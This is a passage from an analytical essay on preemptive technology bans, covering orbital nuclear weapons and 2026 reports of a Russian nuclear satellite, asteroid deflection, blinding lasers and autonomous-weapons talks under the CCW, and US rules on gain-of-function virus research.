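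Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, disclosed the system in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. He said that it did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit, and that the tests probably carried no warhead. His reading is questionable, because Article IV does not mention a complete orbit, and a warhead moving at orbital speed would stay in orbit if its braking rocket failed. But the Americans had little reason to object. The weapon was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead, and the United States was developing satellites that could detect a launch in any direction.

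The Soviet Union deployed 18 fractional orbital missiles. The SALT II agreement of 1979 closed the legal gap that had allowed them by banning them by name. The United States never ratified the agreement, but the Soviet Union had retired the system by 1983. This gap did far less harm than the one Germany had used at Ypres, mainly because the weapon it allowed was not very useful.

### The American accusation of 2024

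Satellites have since become much more important to armies, and a nuclear weapon in orbit could now be useful for destroying them. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a weapon to attack satellites, and unnamed officials described it as nuclear. Russia denied it.

Much of the suspicion fell on Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022. It orbits about 2,000 kilometres up, in a region that most operators avoid because of its strong natural radiation. The Jerusalem Post's *Cosmic malfunction?* reports that American officials think the satellite tests technology for a weapon but do not consider it a weapon itself, while Russia calls it purely scientific. In 2024, tracking companies observed from the ground that it seemed to be tumbling, but they could not tell what it was for. Vaynman and Volpe found the same difficulty with satellites in general.

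The United States and Japan took the matter to the UN Security Council. Their draft resolution restated Article IV and called on countries not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, which the treaty does not forbid. On 24 April 2024, 13 of the 15 members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected that the draft should have covered all weapons in space. Its own text, offered the next month, received seven of the nine votes it needed. There are serious arguments for a wider ban, but they do not explain well why Russia blocked a narrower one that it said it was already obeying.

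The dispute became more urgent in late 2026. In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency said publicly that Russia was developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon that could disable thousands of other satellites (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November three German news organisations published a joint investigation based on Western intelligence warnings. They reported that Russia had finished building a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, several years earlier, kept it near Moscow and could launch it within 60 days.

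It is unclear how confident the intelligence services were. In *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2026) points out that the German stories say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services "assume" it intends to, or that it "apparently plans" to. These are very different claims, and he could not tell which was closest to the original warnings. The stories also all come from a single investigation, so they don't corroborate each other.

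Russian officials called the reports absurd and said Moscow complies with the 1967 treaty. Independent specialists are divided. In elDiarioAR's *¿Guerra nuclear en el espacio?*, Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, calls a nuclear weapon in orbit an extremely stupid idea and doubts that the satellite carries one. Maksim Starchak, a Russian analyst, thinks the Kremlin could launch such a weapon but wants it as a bargaining chip for future arms talks. In Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026), William Alberque, a former NATO official, says a detonation would probably destroy Russia's own satellites and China's.

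By early December nobody had publicly confirmed a nuclear weapon in orbit, according to Fakti.bg's *Zakharova Rejects Claims of Russian Nuclear Weapon in Space*. On 1 December President Trump said the United States was testing weapons in space and was ahead of Russia and China. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty permits such tests in orbit, except of weapons of mass destruction.

If the German reports are right, Russia has not yet broken the treaty, because Article IV applies only once the weapon is in space. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned that there would be practically no effective countermeasures once such a satellite was in orbit, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December*. An inspector with a radiation detector at the launch site might find the weapon before launch, but countries that launch spy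 satellites would worry about inspectors seeing those too.

### What one explosion would do to satellites

More than 13,000 satellites now occupy low Earth orbit, which extends up to 2,000 kilometres above the ground. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic. The initial flash of X-rays disables only 2.9 percent of the satellites, because the rest are too far away or behind the Earth. The radiation belt does most of the damage, raising losses in the central case to 25 percent after a day, 78 percent after three days and 98 percent after a week. If the satellites can tolerate three times as much radiation, 97 percent still fail within 15 days.

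Disabled satellites cannot steer to avoid one another. The model predicts about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with about one without an explosion. Air resistance would gradually remove the lower satellites, but debris higher up would remain for years, and replacement satellites would have to survive the leftover radiation.

Petersen and his colleagues chose the South Atlantic because an explosion there produces one of the most intense belts. The same bomb exploded over parts of the Indian Ocean would produce no lasting belt, because the electrons would soon run into the atmosphere. The radiation tolerances are illustrative rather than measured from real satellites, and the collision estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, has forecast a slower loss, with about a third of the satellites failing within hours or days and the others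 over the following months. In the model's central case, even a bomb a tenth as powerful disables 90 percent of the satellites within about a month.

A large constellation is hard to attack without a nuclear weapon. SpaceX's Starlink has thousands of satellites, and shooting them down one at a time would take thousands of interceptors. FPRI argues that Russia is investing in nuclear options partly because its military thinkers expect the Pentagon to use private constellations, as Ukraine has used Starlink. Article IV was easy to accept in 1967 because orbital bombs were nearly useless. The success of companies such as SpaceX has since made one kind of orbital bomb more tempting, at least to a country that depends less on satellites than its enemies do.

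Space companies therefore have a large stake in a ban that they cannot join or enforce. Starlink also earns much of the money that Musk hopes to use to carry life beyond Earth. A company can add shielding, which in the model makes its satellites last a few days longer, or keep spare satellites on the ground. Otherwise it depends on governments to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

### Sagan and Ostro's warning about asteroids

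In 1994 the American astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned against building asteroid deflection systems too early. An asteroid more than about a kilometre wide could kill much of the world's population, and weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, wanted to prepare nuclear explosives to push one off course. In *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, a letter to the journal Nature, Sagan and Ostro replied that anyone who could reliably push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it.

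They compared two risks. They put the chance of a catastrophic natural impact at about 1 in 100,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per century. They gave no figure for misuse, but after a century that had produced Hitler and Stalin, they saw little reason to believe that the chance of some leader misusing the technology was that low. If a deflection system prevented 90 percent of natural impacts, it would reduce the risk over a century by 0.09 percentage points, so building it would make the world safer only if the chance of catastrophic misuse in the same century was below about 1 in 1,100.

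An attacker would also have many more asteroids to choose from than a defender would have to stop. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, and a circle of that radius has 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. So for each asteroid that hits the Earth, very roughly 3,600 of the same size pass closer than the Moon.

Sagan and Ostro proposed delaying the technology for moving asteroids rather than banning it permanently. They wanted astronomers to find and track the dangerous asteroids first, and development to begin only when one turned out to be on a collision course or political institutions had become more trustworthy. Because the annual risk was so small, they thought the world could wait for decades at least.

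One reply was that an asteroid would make a poor weapon. It would take years to arrive, astronomers could see it coming, and any government able to steer one would already have missiles. Aiming an asteroid at a target is also harder than deflecting one from Earth. A defender has to shift its path by about one Earth radius, in any direction, whereas an attacker might have to shift it by dozens of Earth radii and then hit a small target. These arguments rule out most military uses, but they are less reassuring about a ruler who wants to kill everyone or about an accident, both of which Sagan feared.

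Another reply was that other countries could push the asteroid away again during those years. They would need the technology too, which is an argument for sharing it widely. But sharing it would also allow more people to misuse it. The hardest case for Sagan and Ostro is a comet from the outer solar system, which might give only a year or two of warning. Such comets cause a small part of the total risk, but waiting for one to appear could leave too little time to build anything.

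Astronomers have carried out the search and found about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, none of which is known to threaten the Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates that the chance of an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide is 1 in 6,000 in an average century but only 1 in 120,000 in the next one. At that lower risk, the same system would be worth building only if the chance of misuse was below about 1 in 133,000. The search has therefore made the world safer and strengthened Sagan and Ostro's case against early deflection. Ord considers a deliberate or accidental man-made impact extremely unlikely, but says it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

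### NASA's DART test

NASA nevertheless tested a way to deflect asteroids without explosives. On 26 September 2022 its DART spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kilograms, crashed into Dimorphos at roughly 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the push by timing its orbit. The impact shortened the orbit from 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, while NASA's minimum for success was a change of 73 seconds. The crash threw rock backwards, which acted like rocket exhaust and multiplied the push by about 3.6.

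DART's collision with Dimorphos changed the asteroid's speed along its orbit by 2.7 millimetres a second, which adds up to about 850 kilometres in ten years. The drift can be several times larger for an asteroid orbiting the Sun, but the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so deflecting an asteroid the size of Dimorphos would probably take several such collisions or a longer warning. An asteroid one kilometre wide would be about 300 times as heavy, and the same collision would shift it by only 3 kilometres in ten years. Even a spacecraft 100 times as heavy as DART would shift it by only about 300 kilometres.

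These figures are a partial answer to Sagan and Ostro's objection. A technique that can barely move a 150-metre asteroid could help save a city, or conceivably destroy one, but it could not end civilisation. Astronomers also still need to look for asteroids of this size, since they have found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres.

The danger in asteroid deflection technology comes mostly from nuclear explosives. In *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the US National Research Council concluded that nuclear explosions were the only practical means then available against asteroids wider than a kilometre. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty would forbid a government to keep a nuclear device in orbit in case an asteroid threatened the Earth. The Limited Test Ban Treaty would forbid detonating the device in space, with no exception for saving the Earth.

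A ban on a protective technology can be partial. Governments have been free to search for asteroids and to practise deflecting small ones, while treaties written for other reasons have kept nuclear explosives, the most powerful means of deflection, out of space. This is close to what Sagan and Ostro asked for, and it gives up little protection as long as the search provides decades of warning. It would work badly against a comet. A majority of the parties to the test ban, including the United States, Britain and Russia, would have to approve an amendment allowing a nuclear deflection, and they might have only months to agree on whether the danger was real and who should be trusted to fire.

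## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Governments have considered preemptive bans on blinding lasers and autonomous weapons under the same treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They adopted it in 1980 as a framework for separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, and its parties normally decide by consensus. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used one in battle. Since 2014 they have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, and in November 2026 they put off binding rules again.

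### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs long before arms makers designed any to blind. The eye's lens focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy a person's central vision. In 1988 Sweden twice proposed a ban on using lasers as weapons against people, but found little support. A US Army legal memorandum from that year, now in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cited Sweden's failure as a sign that few governments wanted such a rule.

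The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of military, legal and medical experts between 1989 and 1991. According to *Precedent for Preemption*, Human Rights Watch's 2015 history of the campaign, the experts concluded that blinding lasers would be light and cheap, so they would inevitably spread to terrorists and repressive governments. They thought rich countries might have the lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. This gave generals a selfish reason to support a ban, since their own soldiers would eventually face the weapon.

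The ICRC later told governments that a blinding laser would cost no more than a rifle and that large-scale exports were about to begin. It showed the public photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Nobody had yet seen a blinding laser used in battle, so the photographs linked lasers to the existing stigma against gas.

Human Rights Watch published two reports on blinding lasers in 1995 and found that the United States and China were both developing models meant to damage eyesight. The US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser. It said the device was for finding and disabling enemy gunsights, but the beam could also blind anyone looking through them. The Chinese company Norinco was offering its ZM-87 laser at arms fairs and advertised that it could damage eyes two or three kilometres away.

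The United States changed its position in September 1995, when the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that American forces would not use lasers designed to blind permanently. At the CCW review conference that began the same month, the American delegation agreed to join a consensus provided the new rule did not restrict lasers for targeting, measuring distance or attacking optical equipment. The European Union and Japan set similar conditions. The conference adopted the ban as Protocol IV in October, and the Pentagon ended the rifle laser programme within about a year.

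### What the laser ban leaves legal

Protocol IV forbids parties to use or transfer laser weapons that are "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapons have other uses in combat. Parties may develop, make and store such weapons. The protocol protects people seeing with the naked eye or through glasses or contact lenses, but not someone looking through binoculars. It also exempts blindness caused incidentally by a lawful use of lasers, such as destroying a tank's sights.

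Dazzling lasers, which blind people only temporarily, remain legal too. American troops in Iraq used them to stop drivers who approached checkpoints too fast. A dazzler can do permanent damage at close range, so the protocol requires parties to take all feasible precautions, including training their soldiers. An army may even use a laser to kill. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) calls this distinction "morally bizarre" but argues that it is easy to explain, because governments gave up only the one use they could easily do without.

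A critic writing for Just Security argues against banning particular technologies, because science can make the reasons for a ban obsolete. The ICRC had argued that nothing could replace lost sight, and doctors have since made great progress in treating blindness. But the protocol covers only irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision, so it would no longer ban a weapon if doctors could cure the blindness it caused.

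Crootof reported in 2015 that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no country had used a permanently blinding laser in war. Human Rights Watch claimed that nobody had ever produced one. That seems to be wrong, since Norinco reportedly made about 22 of its ZM-87s before stopping in 2000. No use has been confirmed since 2015. The United States accused China of causing minor injuries to two pilots with lasers in Djibouti in 2018, and the Philippines accused the Chinese coast guard of temporarily blinding a ship's crew in 2023. China denied wrongdoing both times.

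The protocol has no inspectors, so nobody can check what armies have in storage. Using the lasers would be harder to hide, because army doctors would notice if many soldiers arrived with burned retinas. Armies may have held back partly because the weapon is only modestly useful, and not just because of the law. Still, one major power was about to start production and another was looking for customers, so the ban probably prevented at least some blinding.

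### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. It may use AI, but simple sensors and fixed rules can be enough. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes three levels of human control: a person must approve each attack, can watch and intervene, or cannot intervene once the weapon is active.

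Armies want autonomy mainly because human control needs a radio link and time. An enemy can jam the link to a remotely piloted drone, but a drone that finds its own target can carry on without one. If an operator needs a minute to check each target, ten operators would need 20 minutes to approve 200 strikes, while an army that skipped the check could launch all 200 at once.

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that "fully" autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Crootof wrote in the same month that armies were already using autonomous weapons. She had proposed a broad definition earlier that year in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, after finding that nobody had offered a coherent one. For decades, warships have carried missile defences that can fire by themselves, and these fit her definition better than Human Rights Watch's.

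Evidence from recent wars is no clearer. A Turkish-made drone may have hunted down soldiers in Libya in 2020 without human approval, but Creutz notes that governments and manufacturers avoid saying whether such cases count as uses of autonomous weapons. Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия* cites a monitoring group's finding that, as of August 2026, no weapon in routine use could go from detecting a target to hitting it without human involvement. However, drones that steer themselves through the last part of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target or area, had become common. A ban on full autonomy might therefore still be preemptive, though only narrowly.

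### Twelve years of talks

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-profits now called Stop Killer Robots, began calling for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons in 2012–13. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, asked countries to stop developing and testing the weapons while they discussed them. Governments preferred to hold the discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member countries held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

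In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, along with more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) reports that the signatories gave the example of small armed drones that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. They expected such weapons within years. They argued that the weapons would need no rare materials, so every major army could mass-produce them, and that terrorists and dictators would soon buy them on the black market.

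This argument is close to the ICRC's argument that blinding lasers would spread, but it has persuaded fewer generals. A cheap laser would have worked almost as well for a poor army as for a rich one, but the leading military powers may expect to stay ahead in autonomous weapons because their software, sensors and factories are better. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to enforce because they don't require rare materials, so inspectors would have nothing like uranium to track.

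The talks moved slowly. Russia and a few other countries blocked an attempt to raise them to a higher level in November 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*. The expert group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that people remain responsible for what a weapon does, but the 2021 review conference ended without a decision on a treaty. In 2023 the parties told the group to spend up to three years working out the elements of a possible agreement, but not to negotiate one.

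Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote with no vetoes. Its resolutions on the subject are not binding. It passed the first by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. A year later 166 countries voted in favour of another, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. China, India, Israel and Iran were among those that abstained. The United States later joined the opponents. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution calling for negotiations, nine abstained and five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea), according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

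The expert group finished its report on 4 September 2026. It agreed on a description of the weapons, after a decade without one, and on the principle that complying with the law requires human judgement and control. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text by having the group remove references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. Removing the references to design and development makes the text less useful to anyone who wants to stop a weapon before it exists.

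### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide whether to start negotiations. Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. It had also held up the parties' meetings in 2023 and 2024 with procedural objections. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that critics overlook their benefits. It also insists on keeping the talks in the CCW, where it has a veto.

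The United States also rejects a binding treaty. It proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, and its officials have previously argued that precise autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Creutz attributes the American position largely to competition with China. In February 2026 the Pentagon stopped working with Anthropic after the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which it had tried to rule out by contract.

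Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on a treaty and finish them within a year. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* counts 95 parties that supported a treaty. Reports differ on France and Germany. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists them among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a voluntary text. China says it would accept a treaty "when conditions are mature", but it abstained in October and continues to develop the weapons.

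The ICRC wants binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest. A warship's missile defences, which fire at objects far from civilians, could stay in use. The ICRC's lawyers argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible for breaking the law, so a commander has to be able to judge each attack, which requires knowing what the weapon will hit.

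The delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November, agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. At Russia's insistence the text does not mention negotiating a treaty, and the instrument may turn out to be voluntary. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but allowed that the glass might be half empty. Frederico Meyer of Brazil said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that governments have negotiated whole treaties in 15 months.

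### Crootof's case against the precedent

Campaigners have cited the laser ban since the talks began, and supporters of a treaty against superintelligent AI now cite it too. In November 2015 Crootof argued that it was a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. She combined her own study of past bans with one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, and listed 12 conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. She found that autonomous weapons clearly met only one, an active public campaign. The table compares the two weapons on five of the others.

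| Condition for a successful ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Armies have another way to do the same job | Yes, dazzlers | Often not, where people would be too slow or could not survive |
| Armies do not yet rely on the weapon | Met | Not met |
| Its uses and effects are well understood | Yes | No, they are new and could disrupt warfare |
| It causes needless injury | Probably | Not necessarily |
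| The ban has a clear, narrow scope | Yes | No agreement on where autonomy begins |

Another of her conditions is that others can identify violations. A burned retina is evidence of a laser, but a drone strike looks the same whether a person approved it or not. The difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could change overnight. Military records might show who had approved an attack, but no army would open them to its enemy during a war. This is why Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to control.

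The list comes from a small number of bans, and some of its conditions overlap, so the count of one in 12 is only a rough guide. Governments can also create some of the conditions, as they did in September by agreeing on a description. But her main prediction, that countries developing the weapons would resist a ban, has held up for 11 years.

Crootof thought governments might still regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not prohibit them, as they had with nuclear weapons. She suggested a new treaty with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and the spread of the weapons. So far the United States and Russia have resisted binding regulation too, which suggests that she was, if anything, too hopeful.

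### The campaigners' reply

In the report that Crootof was criticising, Human Rights Watch had already accepted that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon that would not have transformed war, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might. It concluded that this difference made a ban more urgent, but Crootof replied that the same difference makes governments less willing to agree to one. Both can be right, because governments may be unwilling to agree to a ban that is urgently needed.

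The campaigners have a better answer to the charge that a ban would be too broad. Governments worried in 1995 that Protocol IV would restrict useful lasers, but it did not. Armies still guide bombs with lasers, and surgeons still correct eyesight with them. Similarly, a ban on fully autonomous weapons need not affect self-driving cars or drones under human control. Human Rights Watch also argued that public revulsion can lead to a ban. It cited the Martens Clause from the Hague conference of 1899, under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people even where no treaty applies. The revulsion at autonomous weapons is at letting a machine decide whom to kill, rather than at the injury, as it was with lasers.

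Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that only an absolute ban would be enough, and that past treaties showed it could work. Campaigners have since become more flexible. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* says that no single treaty is a model and recommends borrowing from several. Stop Killer Robots now wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others.

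A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would be narrower and easier to explain than a ban on all autonomous weapons, and so closer to Protocol IV's ban on blinding lasers. It would still be hard to apply. A drone that recognises tanks might need only new software to recognise soldiers, and an attack on a tank can kill the soldiers inside. Protocol IV handles a similar problem by exempting incidental blindness, but a comparable exemption for people inside vehicles or buildings would allow a great deal of autonomous killing.

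### Consensus and treaties outside the CCW

The consensus rule also applied in 1995, so it cannot explain the different results by itself. The United States could have blocked the laser ban but decided the weapon was not worth defending. Consensus lets the countries that value a weapon most decide whether to ban it, which does little harm if none of them values it much.

The same 1995 conference failed to agree on a ban on landmines, which many armies did value. Canada and other governments then negotiated their own treaty outside the CCW and signed it in 1997. Others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some observers and former military officers think countries should be ready to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons this way. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote.

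A treaty outside the CCW could be stronger because Russia and the United States could not weaken it, and it might create a stigma that affected them even if they didn't join. The landmine treaty did this to some extent, since many countries that never joined stopped exporting mines. But Russia stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A country that gave up autonomous weapons while its neighbour kept them might eventually leave the treaty too. The laser ban avoided this problem because the United States and China, the two countries known to be closest to fielding the weapon, accepted it.

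## Laboratory research on dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria

The virus Elon Musk named would kill every human. No known virus could do that, but some scientists deliberately make viruses more dangerous to learn how an epidemic might start. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to make such viruses as weapons, but no treaty limits the peaceful research. In the United States, which pays for much of this research, the rules are mostly conditions on government grants. Biologists are also debating whether to forbid mirror bacteria, which would be built from molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, but they might be harder to stop than any virus.

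### Asilomar and the pause on gene splicing

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Three years later he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments in combining DNA from different species. Nobody had been hurt, and the signatories admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, but as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

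About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones, and to keep postponing a few. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these decisions into guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them within a few years because the feared harms did not appear. By then scientists had used the technique to make human insulin, which a permanent ban would have prevented.

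Asilomar, often cited as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, shows that they can stop before anyone is hurt. But the field was so small that the organisers knew most of the people in it, and the participants expected to return to work soon. The agenda also excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

NIH's guidelines applied only to institutions that took its money, and private companies followed them voluntarily. The current version has the same limit (NIH, 2026). In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing it with a policy on all biohazards, which its *Request for Comment* (2026) calls part of a "paradigm shift". Compliance would still be a condition of funding.

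### The bird flu experiments

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams disclosed that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other at the University of Wisconsin, both with NIH funding. None of the ferrets that caught the viruses through the air died, though early news reports suggested otherwise, but nobody could be sure what either virus would do in humans.

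In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. Meanwhile the board read revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both in full by June 2012, although the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

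This pause was a smaller sacrifice than it appeared, because the researchers had already finished the disputed experiments and wanted time to explain the benefits of the work to governments. The board was arguing about secrecy after Fouchier had described his results at a conference. A review before anyone funded the experiments would have been far more useful, and American officials spent the next decade trying to design one.

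### The case for the research and the case against it

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent to give it an ability, such as spreading more easily or infecting a new species. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* lists the purposes of this research as predicting how viruses will evolve, designing vaccines and preparing other defences. If scientists know which changes let a bird virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in infected poultry and decide which strains most need a vaccine. Many ordinary experiments also alter viruses, for example to test whether they could become resistant to a drug.

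Opponents reply that the most dangerous experiments add little to pandemic preparation. A mutation that helps one strain spread may do nothing in another, and manufacturers usually have to wait for the pandemic strain to appear before they can make a well-matched vaccine. Scientists can learn a lot from viruses that have already infected people, or from parts of a virus that cannot spread. So to justify an experiment, its supporters have to show that it would save more lives than safer research with the same money, which is much harder than showing it would be useful.

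The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escapes led to one death outside the laboratory. A flu strain that reappeared in 1977 after a 20-year absence was so similar to samples from the 1950s that most researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for one year on a dangerous flu virus that spreads easily had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 9.5 percent chance of starting at least one. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

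The two estimates differ more than a millionfold, mainly because they treat safeguards differently. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. But one badly trained worker, or a sample mislabelled as harmless, can make several fail at once. Fouchier was right that Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on records from laboratories that lacked some of his precautions. But his own figure is hard to believe, because no laboratory has a safety record long enough to support it.

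### American rules from 2014 to 2025

Three accidents at government laboratories came to light in 2014. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and they had also sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Other staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on flu and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had grants to pause. The moratorium affected 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. It was to last until the government had a better policy, which took three years.

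Under the 2017 policy, a panel of officials reviewed projects likely to create a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The policy exempted surveillance and vaccine development. Funding agencies decided which projects to refer, and the panel reviewed only three in its first five years. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, critics argued that NIH should have referred coronavirus research it had supported in Wuhan. NIH answered that the work had not met the policy's definition. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals, but suspicion of a laboratory origin made the technical argument about definitions political.

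The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024 and gave universities a year to prepare. COGR, an association of American research institutions, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the list of agents and experiments that need review. In an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Donald Trump told officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

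In June NIH began ending its support for such research in "countries of concern" and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspending its support for the research elsewhere, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that scientists had 13 days to declare any work the agency had missed. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that NIH had suspended dozens of grants, including grants for research "long recognized as essential to public health".

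### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came almost 11 months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent that is likely to have one of seven results and could seriously harm society. The prohibited results are:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
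- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out or that people have eradicated

Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such experiments, welcomes the list in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and says it rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy is stricter than the reviews of 2017 and 2024, but less absolute than Bhattacharya suggests. Its scope depends mostly on what counts as serious harm, and according to a footnote, readers should weigh that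 harm against any help the research might give to vaccines and treatments. An independent board will review borderline projects, which can go ahead if it finds they fall outside the prohibition.

Scientists must declare in writing whether their projects fall under the definition. If a declaration is false, they or their institution can lose federal biology funding for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists report no problem, so a false one may have only a one-in-four chance of being audited in a given year. But even that chance may deter a large university, because it would lose so much money.

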